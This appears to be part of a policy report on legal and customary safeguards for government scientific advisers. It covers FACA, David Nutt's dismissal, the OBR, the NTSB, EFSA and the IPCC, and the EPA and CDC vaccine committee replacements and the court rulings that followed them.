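4. Announce each meeting in advance, let the public attend and submit comments, keep minutes, and make the committee's papers available.
5. Review periodically whether the government still needs the committee. Most committees lapse after two years unless the agency renews them.

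The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires public notice of meetings, so outsiders knew in advance what the canceled November meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) was for. But FACA could not make the council meet. An agency can also close a meeting to the public for reasons such as classified information. A federal employee must approve the agenda and attend, and can adjourn the meeting. Subcommittees that report only to the main committee can usually meet in private.

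The rule most relevant to political control is that a committee's advice must not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". The appointing authority is the official who picks the members. The rule appears in *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013) from the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal committees.

That rule is weaker than it looks. It clearly binds committees that Congress creates. For committees that the president or an agency creates, such as PCAST, its requirements apply only "to the extent they are applicable", and the National Academies note that the act does not define that extent. The act also has no penalty for officials who pressure a committee, no protection for members against dismissal, and no rule about asking candidates for their political views. A member of Congress raised the question of political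 views in 2004 with the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency (GAO's *Legal Principles Applicable to Selection of Federal Advisory Committee Members* (2004)).

Agencies can also avoid the ethics rules by how they classify committee members. Members who advise on the government's behalf are "special government employees" and must follow conflict-of-interest rules, while "representatives", who speak for an outside group such as an industry, do not have to. Nazzaro's 2008 testimony to Congress, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found some agencies wrongly appointing most or all of their members as representatives. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* adds that some may have continued after the government clarified its guidance, and that the General Services Administration has limited authority to make agencies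 comply. Courts have not always enforced the rules on committees either. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, a case about trade committees, Smith (2008) held that judges could not review whether the membership was fairly balanced.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so it would not normally require a body like the Super Intelligence Force to open its meetings to the public. The Homeland Security Act also lets the secretary of homeland security exempt advisory committees from FACA, and Biden ordered the department to use that section to create its AI Safety and Security Board.

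The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) adds paperwork and delay, and committee members who know that reporters are listening may be less candid. An official who wants a quick answer can instead phone several executives one at a time, which FACA does not cover.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

Britain wrote its current rules after a minister dismissed an adviser for his public comments. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at the University of Bristol, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises on how strictly the law should treat each drug. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice, and the next month it rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy into a less strict one. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, reprimanded Nutt that winter for comparing the dangers of ecstasy and horse riding.

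In a July lecture at King's College London, Nutt described the risk of psychotic illness from smoking cannabis as "relatively small" (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*) and accused Smith of distorting and devaluing research. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which had invited him, published an edited version of the lecture on October 29 (Garside, *Open letter to the Home Secretary*). Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt the next day.

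Johnson said he had no complaint about the council's work. He said in The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson* that a chair's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy on drugs". He also objected that Nutt had reopened the debate in the national media without telling the department first.

Johnson had a point about surprise, since ministers find it harder to work with an adviser who campaigns against them without warning. But Nutt was an unpaid outsider presenting research at a university, and the council's advice on cannabis was already public. He could hardly have explained that advice without criticizing a policy that contradicted it. Other members of the council resigned in protest, and a critic quoted by Cannabis NI put their number at five.

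The Misuse of Drugs Act of 1971 required the government to have a council and to consult it, but did not limit the reasons for dismissing its members.

### What the British principles and code require

In December 2009 the House of Commons science committee asked for a set of principles on independent advice to become part of the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules for ministers' conduct (UK Parliament, *Report on independent scientific advice to government*, 2009). The government published its *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) the following March. It then told ministers, in a new line of the Ministerial Code, to have regard to these principles.

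Under the principles, advisers may publish their research and talk to the media independently of the government. They may also make their advice public when it conflicts with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. A committee decides when to publish its advice after discussing the timing with the government, and ministers should not criticize or reject the advice before then. A minister inclined to reject it should normally meet the chair first, and should later explain the decision in public without misrepresenting the evidence.

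These rules would have protected most of what Nutt did. But under them, advisers and government should also not "undermine mutual trust". *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* (Corbyn, 2010) reports that the final text omitted a draft phrase about working together "to reach a shared position" but kept the words about trust despite protests from eminent academics. Johnson said he dismissed Nutt because he had lost confidence in him, and a minister could still give much the same reason today. An adviser who objects can complain to the department's chief scientific adviser and then to the government's. Both work for the government, and the principles give neither the power to reverse a dismissal.

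The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) adds practical detail:

- Departments should recruit through an open and fair process and specify the minimum and maximum length of membership beforehand.
- Members declare their interests, which the committee publishes online, and withdraw from discussions in which they have a conflict.
- Ministers may observe meetings, but the published minutes should record what they contributed.
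- Committees publish agendas, minutes and normally their final advice. When members cannot agree, the record includes the majority and minority positions.
- Committees use non-disclosure agreements only as a last resort and publish how many they have issued.

The code also sets out what to do when a department seems to ignore or misread the advice. The chair first talks to the policy staff and then to the department's chief scientific adviser. If the issue is important enough, the department's top civil servant and the government's chief scientific adviser may join the discussion. If the two sides still disagree, the chair should be free to explain the science in public. This gives officials several chances to correct an honest misunderstanding before a public disagreement embarrasses the minister.

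But the code is only guidance and does not stop a minister from dismissing a member or rejecting a qualified candidate. In 2019 Alex Stevens resigned from Nutt's old council over what he called "political vetting". The Independent reported that a minister had blocked suitable applicants who criticized drug policy on social media. One was Niamh Eastwood, the head of a drugs charity, who had impressed the interview panel.

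The principles also exclude civil servants, including the UK institute's staff. If ministers appointed an outside council to advise the institute, the council's members would be freer to speak than the institute staff who ran the tests.

Under the code, committees also should not publish advice or seek publicity during an election campaign, so voters may not see a relevant report until after they have voted.

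### A forecaster whom the chancellor cannot dismiss alone

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has much stronger protection. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, set it up in 2010 to take the official budget forecasts away from the Treasury, whose ministers had reason to prefer optimistic ones. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* established it in law.

The chancellor nominates the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee must consent to the appointment. The committee can also veto the appointment of the two other members responsible for the forecasts. All three can serve at most two five-year terms. The chancellor can dismiss them only on listed grounds, including misconduct, bankruptcy and more than three months' unauthorized absence from meetings. A minister could stretch one of the grounds, being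 "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job, so the committee must also consent to any dismissal. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), Osborne wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body".

The act also gives the OBR a right to any government information it reasonably needs and the power to require officials to explain that information. The OBR must publish forecasts twice a year, so a chancellor cannot simply cancel an inconvenient one. It has also recently gained the right to replace departments' spending plans with its own, more realistic estimates.

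Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR from 2020 to 2025, told MPs that the legal framework was very strong and that he and his predecessor, Robert Chote, had relied on it from time to time, according to the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026). Hughes also described a review of the OBR's record from 2010 to 2023, which showed that its forecasts were more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's had been up to three years ahead, but less accurate four and five years ahead. This is only moderate evidence that independence improved the forecasts, because the OBR carried out the review itself and the two institutions faced different economic shocks.

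The OBR is independent, but it does not control policy or even recommend it. Chote pointed out that a chancellor can publicly disagree with a forecast and present another view. Of about 55 similar bodies worldwide, only two produce forecasts that bind their governments.

Its protections have three notable gaps:

- Money. The Treasury decides how much to pay the OBR and on what conditions.
- Staff. In Chote's time the OBR had only six economists forecasting the wider economy, and relied on the equivalent of 125 full-time officials in other departments for details of taxes and spending.
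- Vacancies. The committee can reject a candidate but cannot make the chancellor nominate one.

Vacancies became a problem after Hughes resigned in December 2025. The Treasury did not open its search for a successor until February 20 (Markson, 2026, *HMT launches search for next OBR chair*) and took more than six months to nominate Jonathan Haskel. It then gave the committee three weeks' notice of the hearing, although MPs had previously recommended four and a half months (Beyond the Vote, 2026, *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair*). The committee approved Haskel but warned that future committees could ignore requests to move so quickly. The veto also depends on MPs' willingness to defy their own party. In September 2026, the governing Labour Party held seven of the committee's 11 seats.

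Hughes's resignation also illustrates a drawback of independence. The OBR ran its own website outside the government's network, apparently to keep its distance from the Treasury, according to an MP's remarks to the Commons in Westminster Brief's *OBR*. In November 2025 outsiders used a weakness in the site to read the OBR's forecast before the chancellor presented the budget. Hughes took responsibility and resigned. The OBR published its next set of documents through the Treasury while it fixed its own system.

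Politicians have continued to blame the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for forecasts that leave them little money to spend. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee rejected calls for fundamental changes to the OBR's independence (UK Parliament, *Don't shoot the messenger*, 2026).

### Fixed terms and party balance at the NTSB

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes and other transport accidents. The government's aviation regulator is sometimes partly to blame for them, so in 1974 Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation.

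The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and at least three must have technical qualifications in fields such as accident reconstruction or safety engineering, according to the statute on GovInfo. The president also chooses a chair from among them for a three-year term, which requires a separate Senate vote, according to the NTSB. The 2011 copy of the statute from the Government Publishing Office permits removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

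Fixed terms work best when combined with for-cause removal rules, which limit the grounds for dismissal. Without those limits, a five-year term only sets the date by which a president must reappoint or replace someone. A poor appointee who has that protection but no fixed term could stay in place for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the combination has made officials considerably more independent of presidents, though an appointee may still choose to follow the president's wishes.

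Courts have now removed half of this combination, the protection from being fired. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's firing of a trade commissioner who had similar protection (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)), and on October 31 a lower court applied that ruling to the NTSB (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*). Trump had already fired two NTSB members, and the second firing, in March, left the board short-staffed with more than 1,000 investigations open (Funk's *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (2026)).

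The party limit is still in force, but it works less well without limits on dismissal. A president cannot give all five seats to one party's members but can fire members of the other party and leave their seats empty. Even when the board is full, party balance is a crude safeguard for technical work, since an engineer's party membership is little indication of how well they can read a flight recorder.

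Other protections do not depend on who can fire the members. When the board sends the White House a budget request or draft testimony, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and officials may not demand to review the document first. Its investigators also draw on companies' knowledge by inviting the aircraft maker and the airline to help gather facts, but those companies' employees do not take part in deciding the probable cause. This process is slow, often taking one to two years for a major investigation, and companies can still influence which facts investigators notice.

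### Declared interests at the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on the safety of products such as pesticides and food additives. Its rules mainly respond to critics' fears that the companies selling those products would influence its experts, rather than to worries about political pressure.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recruits members of its scientific panels through an open call. Candidates list their jobs, consulting work, research grants and investments from recent years, along with relevant interests of close family members. EFSA's staff compare the list with the panel's subjects. Members must update their declarations every year, and EFSA publishes them. Before each meeting, members also declare any interest in the agenda items, and they stay out of discussions in which they have a conflict.

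A policy that EFSA adopted in 2017 generally bars people from a panel if they have worked for or advised a company in its field within the past two years, hold shares in such a company, or get more than 25% of their research budget in that field from the private sector. The ban on recent company advisers fits Pham-Kanter's evidence from the US drug regulator.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules exclude some useful experts. In a narrow specialty, many of the scientists who know a chemical best have worked with the companies that make it, because those companies pay for much of the research. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) can invite such people as "hearing experts", who answer questions but do not draft or vote on the conclusions. The panel gains some of their knowledge this way, but it may not know what to ask. Campaigners have criticized the rules as too lax. In 2013 Corporate Europe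 Observatory reported that more than half of EFSA's experts had conflicts of interest, using a broader definition than EFSA did.

Declarations also don't address the source of the evidence. Companies seeking product approval generally pay for the safety studies that EFSA's panels assess. A 2019 EU law therefore requires them to register those studies in advance, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. The same law extended panel members' terms from three years to five and put a representative of every EU country on EFSA's management board. This gave governments more influence over the board, which appoints the experts, but the experts still write the scientific opinions.

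### Governments that approve a summary line by line

Most of the other safeguards keep politicians away from the text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets them into the room, but only after scientists have written the report and with those scientists present. The panel has worked for 195 governments on the following pattern:

1. Governments agree on the outline of a report.
2. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, makes the selection based on expertise and a balance of regions and backgrounds.
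3. The authors write several drafts. Outside experts and governments comment, and the authors must respond to every comment.
4. Delegates meet to approve the summary for policymakers one line at a time, by consensus. Authors can reject wording that the full report does not support.
5. Governments accept the full report as a whole without editing it line by line.

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who dealt with more than 78,000 comments. A government can therefore object to a finding in front of other governments, but it cannot quietly have the chapter rewritten. It is also harder for a government to dismiss a summary after its own delegates have approved each sentence.

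This safeguard causes delay and sometimes removes content. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, delegates cut charts from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the grouping could have affected negotiations over who should cut emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write the report, complained that governments had also deleted almost three-quarters of the text on international cooperation. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. The panel's sixth round of assessments took from 2015 to 2023, and an AI panel that slow would end up describing models no longer in use.

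The *International AI Safety Report* avoids some of this delay by letting its writers decide what to do with governments' comments. But it lacks the advantage of the IPCC's process, in which governments formally endorse findings they may later want to deny.

### Which protections are law?

| Body | Appointment | Term | Dismissal | Publication | Funding | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US committees under FACA | Usually the president or an agency, with balanced viewpoints | Varies; most committees lapse after 2 years unless renewed | Usually at will | Open meetings and papers, with exceptions | Host agency | Conflict rules cover government advisers but not "representatives" |
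| British scientific advisory committees | Ministers or officials, after an open process | Limits set in advance | Code sets no limit on ministers | Committee decides timing after talking to government | Sponsoring department | Published; members withdraw if conflicted |
| OBR | Chancellor, with MPs' consent for the top three | 5 years, twice at most | Listed grounds, with MPs' consent for the top three | Forecasts required by law | Treasury | Appointment terms and the OBR's own rules |
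| NTSB | President, with Senate consent; at most three from one party | 5 years | For cause on paper; at will under 2026 rulings | Reports required by law | Congress | Federal ethics rules |
| EFSA panels | Management board, after an open call | 5 years, renewable | Possible for breaking independence rules | Opinions and minority views required by law | EU budget | Published yearly; recent industry work usually disqualifies |
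| IPCC authors | Governments and observers nominate, bureau selects | One report | No government can remove an author alone | Governments approve the summary line by line | Voluntary government contributions | Disclosed under the panel's own policy |

FACA is a law, and the main protections of the OBR, NTSB and EFSA are also set out in legislation. EFSA's two-year exclusion and 25% limit are its own policy, which its board can change without a new law. The British principles and code are government policy, and the IPCC's member governments adopted its procedures without a treaty.

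Many of the other safeguards are customs rather than laws. Trump broke no law when he appointed only one university scientist to PCAST, nor did the Treasury when it nominated Haskel so late. Such customs can last for decades while every government sees some benefit in them, but a minister who no longer does can ignore them immediately.

Legislation is harder to ignore, though the NTSB rulings show that a court can make part of it ineffective without a vote in Congress. In Britain, a government with a majority could repeal the OBR's protections, but it would have to defend the change in Parliament, whereas Johnson did not need Parliament's approval to dismiss Nutt.

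## What happened when governments replaced their scientific advisers?

In two well-documented American cases, nothing stopped politicians from dismissing their scientific advisers, but judges later undid part of what followed. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule kept many university scientists off the agency's committees for two and a half years before courts struck it down. In March 2026 a judge suspended most of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointees to the government's vaccine committee, but the 17 experts Kennedy had dismissed did not get their seats back.

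### The EPA's ban on advisers with grants

Congress requires the EPA to have two important committees of outside scientists. The Science Advisory Board reviews the research behind the agency's rules. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises on how much pollution the law should allow in outdoor air.

On October 31, 2017, Scott Pruitt, the EPA's administrator, barred people who held EPA research grants from serving on any of the agency's committees, unless they worked for a state, local or tribal government. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years, and that advisers should not depend on the agency they advised.

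A scientist who hopes for another grant has a reason not to annoy the agency, but outside experts reviewed proposals before the EPA awarded grants, and ethics rules already kept advisers out of decisions about their own funding. Pruitt excluded people with public funding, most of whom worked at universities, but set no similar limit for scientists paid by regulated industries. Representative Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, criticized the lack of such a limit at a 2019 hearing (Government Executive, 2019). The European Food Safety Authority, by contrast, excludes people with recent industry ties.

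### A panel that no law required

In October 2018 Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists. They had been helping the clean air committee review the limits on fine particles, which come from burning fuel and can lodge deep in the lungs. Wheeler wanted a faster review and left the work to the committee's seven members. They told him in April 2019 that they lacked some of the expertise they needed, and asked him to bring the panel back or appoint a similar one. He instead gave them a dozen consultants, who answered questions in writing.

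The Clean Air Act required the committee but not the panel, so Wheeler could legally remove most of the specialists from the review.

The former panel members met anyway in October 2019, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They concluded that the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic meter was too weak and recommended 8 to 10. Most of the official committee favored keeping the limit, and the EPA kept it in December 2020. Under President Biden, the agency lowered it to 9 in February 2024.

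### What the auditors found

When the EPA evaluates candidates for its advisory committees, career staff are supposed to write down which ones they consider best qualified and why. GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) found that the agency had skipped this step for the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee. The EPA appointed 20 new members to the two committees in fiscal year 2018 without the written assessments, according to EcoWatch's *Government Watchdog*.

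The auditors also found that no ethics official had signed 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms they reviewed. Donna Vizian, a senior EPA official, blamed the ethics lapses on a staff shortage that she said the agency had fixed. But she called the finding about skipped assessments inaccurate and unsuccessfully asked GAO to delete it, as Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds* reported.

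Without the missing paperwork, outsiders cannot tell from the record whether the new members were good choices. Christopher Zarba, who ran the Science Advisory Board's staff office until 2018, told BuzzFeed News (*Trump’s EPA Picked Science Advisors By A Secret Process*) that the old process had matched members' expertise to upcoming reviews.

The changes were also concentrated in a few committees. GAO compared membership and turnover at 18 EPA committees after January 2017 with the same period after Barack Obama took office in 2009, and found notable differences at only four. GAO could recommend that the EPA follow its own process, but it had no power to cancel an appointment.

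### Three court rulings in 2020

Scientists and advocacy groups challenged Pruitt's grant rule in several courts. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for it, and in April she struck it down. The same month, an appeals court in Washington found that the agency had ignored the Office of Government Ethics, which had long allowed grant holders to serve on such committees. The EPA announced in June that it would not appeal the New York ruling.

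The judges struck down the ban because it was poorly explained, so a later administrator could impose a similar one with a better explanation. The ban had also been in force for most of the particle review, and striking it down did not reopen the work that scientists had missed.

The third ruling had less effect on the EPA but more on what came later. In March 2020 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of New England, decided that judges can review whether an agency has balanced a committee fairly, as FACA requires. The appeals court for the western states had ruled the opposite way in 2008, so anyone who wanted to challenge a committee's membership now had a good reason to sue in Boston, where the First Circuit's ruling applied.

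### Biden's EPA dismisses both committees

In March 2021 Michael Regan, Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee, more than 40 people. He said the agency needed to restore trust in its science. His reasons included the grant rule, the disbanded panel and GAO's finding about the skipped assessments. He invited the dismissed members to reapply.

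Critics objected that this too was political. Regan removed people before their terms ended, regardless of their qualifications, because of how his opponents had appointed them. Tony Cox, the former chair of the clean air committee, and Stanley Young, another former adviser, sued, arguing that the new committees were unbalanced because they had no members from industry. In 2022, a judge declined to suspend the committees.

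Regan's choice of Lianne Sheppard as the new chair of the clean air committee gave the critics another argument. Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, was well qualified, but she had served on the disbanded panel and had been a plaintiff in the First Circuit case.

Regan followed a more open process than his predecessors. The EPA invited nominations, published the candidates' names and took public comments, so outsiders could compare the people he chose with those he passed over. This openness is a good defense of the appointments but a weaker one of the dismissals. Instead of dismissing members, he could have restored the specialist panel at once and filled the committees' seats as terms expired, although this would have left his opponents' appointees in place during some important reviews.

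In January 2025, about a week after Donald Trump returned to office, the EPA again dismissed every member of both committees. Removing all the members had been an exceptional step, but both parties had now done it within four years.

### Kennedy's case against the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, and the CDC has usually adopted its advice. Its recommendations matter more than most advisory committees' because federal law ties benefits to them. For example, most private insurers must cover the recommended vaccines at no cost to the patient.

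Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 committee members on June 9, 2025. He argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it approved every vaccine put before it. His department also gave a more openly political reason, that the Biden administration had appointed every member, including 13 in 2024, and that Trump's officials could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028. The department was objecting to an intended effect of staggered terms, which exist partly to prevent a new government from replacing everyone at once.

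Kennedy's evidence on conflicts of interest was weak. He cited a 2009 inspector general's report that found at least one omission in 97% of the disclosure forms it examined. But that report covered advisers across the CDC in 2007, and an omission doesn't necessarily mean that an adviser hid a payment. Later research contradicted his account of the committee. A peer-reviewed study by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in August 2025, found that reported conflicts had reached historic lows by 2024, with the share of committee members reporting one down from 43% in 2000 to 5% (cited in AJMC, 2026).

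The study could not count conflicts of interest that members had not disclosed. Possible undisclosed conflicts would have been a reason to audit the disclosures or remove particular members, but Kennedy did not publish evidence against each of the 17.

### The replacements

Kennedy named the first new members two days after the dismissals. Officials had traditionally spent about two years selecting members. They invited nominations widely, collected references and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the candidates. District judge Brian Murphy (2026) calculated in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the new process took less than four months, even if it began the day Kennedy took office.

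Murphy examined the members' qualifications one by one. By early 2026 the committee had 15 members. He assumed that the two newest were qualified, because Kennedy had appointed them after the plaintiffs filed their motion, and assessed the other 13 from the evidence he had:

- He found no relevant vaccine experience for six of them: a pharmacist, an obstetrician, a psychiatrist, a pediatric cardiologist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon.
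- He judged that three more had some relevant background but not enough. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, had written only two papers about vaccines. Robert Malone had worked on early mRNA technology more than 30 years before. Catherine Stein, an epidemiologist, had mainly studied tuberculosis and other infections.
- That left four with meaningful experience.

Several of the new members had also publicly doubted vaccines, according to BioSpace's *Kennedy Names New ACIP Members as Panel Quiets COVID-19 Vaccine Developers*, but Murphy did not rely on those opinions. He accepted that many members were experts in their own fields, but wrote that they appeared "distinctly unqualified" for this committee's work. He allowed that better evidence might change his view of individuals, since the government had given him little more than the short biographies on the committee's website.

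### What changed, and who decided

| Date | Change | Who decided | After the March 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | No COVID-19 vaccine recommendation for pregnant women; individual decisions for healthy children | Kennedy, without the committee | Still in effect |
| June 2025 | Stop using flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal | New committee | Suspended |
| September 2025 | Individual decisions on COVID-19 vaccines for adults and children | New committee | Suspended |
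| December 2025 | Individual decisions on hepatitis B vaccine for most newborns | New committee, 8 votes to 3 | Suspended |
| January 2026 | Vaccines recommended for all children cut from 17 to 11 | CDC's acting director, without the committee | Suspended |

An "individual decision" means that a doctor and patient discuss whether to vaccinate, whereas a routine recommendation makes vaccination the default. The largest change followed Trump's request in December 2025 for a vaccine schedule closer to those of other rich countries. To make it, the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, bypassed even the committee Kennedy had chosen and relied on advice from the heads of three other health agencies.

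O'Neill had the job because the White House had fired Susan Monarez in August 2025, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her as CDC director. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she promise in advance to approve the committee's recommendations. Kennedy denied this. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor, had voted to confirm Kennedy after saying that Kennedy had promised to keep the committee's recommendations unchanged. The changes went ahead despite that promise and the Senate's confirmation of Monarez.

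### The March 2026 ruling

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in Massachusetts, where the First Circuit's 2020 ruling applied. Murphy relied on that ruling when he blocked the 13 appointments on March 16, 2026. The committee's charter required members to know about immunization, and the health department had its own plan for balancing the membership. Officials had departed from both without explanation, so Murphy concluded that the committee probably violated FACA. He also suspended the votes its members had taken.

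Murphy suspended the January schedule for a different reason. Congress had named the committee in laws on private insurance, Medicaid, veterans' health care and free vaccines for children, and he reasoned that those laws would make little sense if the CDC could ignore the committee altogether. The government's lawyer had argued that judges could not review the schedule. When Murphy asked whether that would be true even if the CDC encouraged people to catch measles, the lawyer said it would.

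But the ruling was preliminary, and Murphy called irreparable harm a close question. The ruling left the dismissals in place. It also left Kennedy's May 2025 COVID-19 decision in place, because Murphy was not sure he could still review it.

### An empty committee and a new charter

The administration appealed only the block on the appointments, not the suspension of the January schedule or the votes. The First Circuit heard the case on October 6. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained his legal authority for suspending the members or why the suspension was justified, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*. A reversal on that point would bring back Kennedy's appointees without deciding whether they were qualified.

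By the hearing, the committee had not met since the ruling and had canceled two meetings. This was a problem for people who wanted newer vaccines. Government lawyers argued in *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that nobody could add a newly licensed vaccine to the schedule while the committee could not act. The suspended votes also included one to recommend clesrovimab, a new product that protects babies against a common lung infection. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether that recommendation still stands, which could affect insurance coverage.

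The administration was partly responsible for the delay, because Murphy had deliberately left it free to appoint a lawful committee. The administration's lawyers replied that Murphy might block new appointees too, but a careful selection under the old process would have been easy to defend.

Officials instead renewed the committee's charter in the spring of 2026 for two years and widened the kinds of expertise that qualify someone to serve. The new charter also tells the committee to pay more attention to vaccine safety and gaps in the evidence. Murphy had used the old charter to decide what the committee needed, so the next appointees may qualify under the new one even though the last ones fell short under the old. A federal regulation had also required agencies to write balance plans for their committees, but the government dropped that requirement in December 2025. On May 29 Trump ordered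 the CDC and the committee to consider the suspended January schedule again.

In a separate lawsuit, a federal judge in California let a group of states go ahead with their challenge to the cuts to childhood vaccine recommendations, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*. The states say the cuts could raise the cost of their health programs and force them to change their laws.

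### Doctors and states issue their own advice

Medical societies and states acted without waiting for the courts. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own childhood vaccine schedule in August 2025 and recommended COVID-19 vaccines for children under two. The country's main society of obstetricians continued to recommend the vaccines during pregnancy. The Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota gathered experts to review new evidence in public, much as the federal committee used to.

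California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance, which issued its first joint recommendations in September 2025. New York, Massachusetts and several of their neighbors set up a similar group. By early 2026 roughly half the states had said they would not follow some or all of the CDC's changes to the childhood schedule, according to KFF.

These groups could replace the committee's expertise more easily than its legal force. California and Massachusetts began requiring state-regulated insurers to cover vaccines the state recommended. But states cannot regulate the health plans of many large employers. The health insurers' trade association promised that its members would keep covering all the vaccines recommended as of September 1, 2025, but only until the end of 2026.

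The groups offering substitute advice also came under pressure. On the day the American Academy of Pediatrics published its vaccine schedule, Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and warned that doctors who departed from the CDC's list might lose their legal protection from lawsuits over vaccine injuries. Vaccine makers do donate to the academy, so his complaint about its independence was fair to raise. In December 2025 the health department cancelled about $12 million in grants to the academy, and the following month a judge ordered the department to restore them.

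Experts outside government could respond quickly because they had the same information as the federal committee. Drug companies publish their trials, and any qualified group can review them. Outsiders would find it much harder to replace the US center because they lack its access to unreleased models.

### Did trust recover?

Kennedy said he had replaced the committee to restore public trust, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*. KFF's polls suggest the opposite happened. They asked Americans whether they trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines:

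| Poll | Share who trusted the CDC |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 63% |
| July 2025, a month after the dismissals | 57% |
| September 2025 | 50% |
| January 2026 | 47% |

Trust in the CDC was falling before Kennedy took office, and the polls cannot separate the effect of replacing the committee from the effects of Monarez's firing, large staff cuts or Kennedy's statements about vaccines. Most of the decline since 2023 was among Democrats. Republicans, who already had little trust in the agency, did not trust it more after a Republican administration took control of its advice.

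In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, more people said they would follow the American Academy of Pediatrics than the CDC if the two disagreed. So some of the trust the CDC lost seems to have moved to other experts, which reduces the harm to people who know where to find those experts' advice.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

Advisers usually serve at will, but Congress had protected the heads of many independent agencies from being fired without cause. The Supreme Court removed most of that protection on June 29, 2026. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming any of the causes listed in the law. The justices ruled six to three that he could, and overruled a 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

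Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive power" to a single president. He argued that anyone who uses that power on the president's behalf must answer to the president, and that an official the president cannot fire does not. The commission clearly used executive power, because it made binding rules, decided cases and sued companies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it.

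Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains what the decision left open:

- **The Federal Reserve.** In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the central bank's governors because of its distinct history. Sotomayor asked why only this agency should be an exception.
- **Lower-ranking officials.** The Court did not decide whether Congress can still limit the dismissal of "inferior officers", whom a department head appoints and supervises.
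- **Bodies without executive power.** Roberts did not fully define that power, but wrote that an agency uses it when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties".

The US center only tests and advises. It cannot order a company to do anything, so a law protecting its director might survive even though the trade commission's did not. But the October ruling on the NTSB, which mostly investigates and recommends, suggests that it might not, so Congress would be taking a risk by relying on for-cause protection alone.

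The decision still lets Congress provide other kinds of protection by requiring Senate confirmation, a quorum, or particular procedures. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. The decision doesn't affect members of advisory councils such as PCAST, who already had no protection from dismissal.

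### Which safeguards held?

| Safeguard | At the EPA | At the vaccine committee |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on dismissal | None; two presidents' officials removed both committees | None; all 17 members lost their seats |
| Staggered terms | Did not prevent mass dismissals | Did not prevent mass dismissal |
| Duty to explain decisions | Ended the grant rule after two and a half years | Helped block the appointments and the January schedule |
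| FACA's balance rule | The 2020 ruling let judges enforce it | Blocked 13 appointments after nine months |
| A role written into law | Kept the clean air committee but not its specialist panel | Blocked the January schedule after ten weeks |
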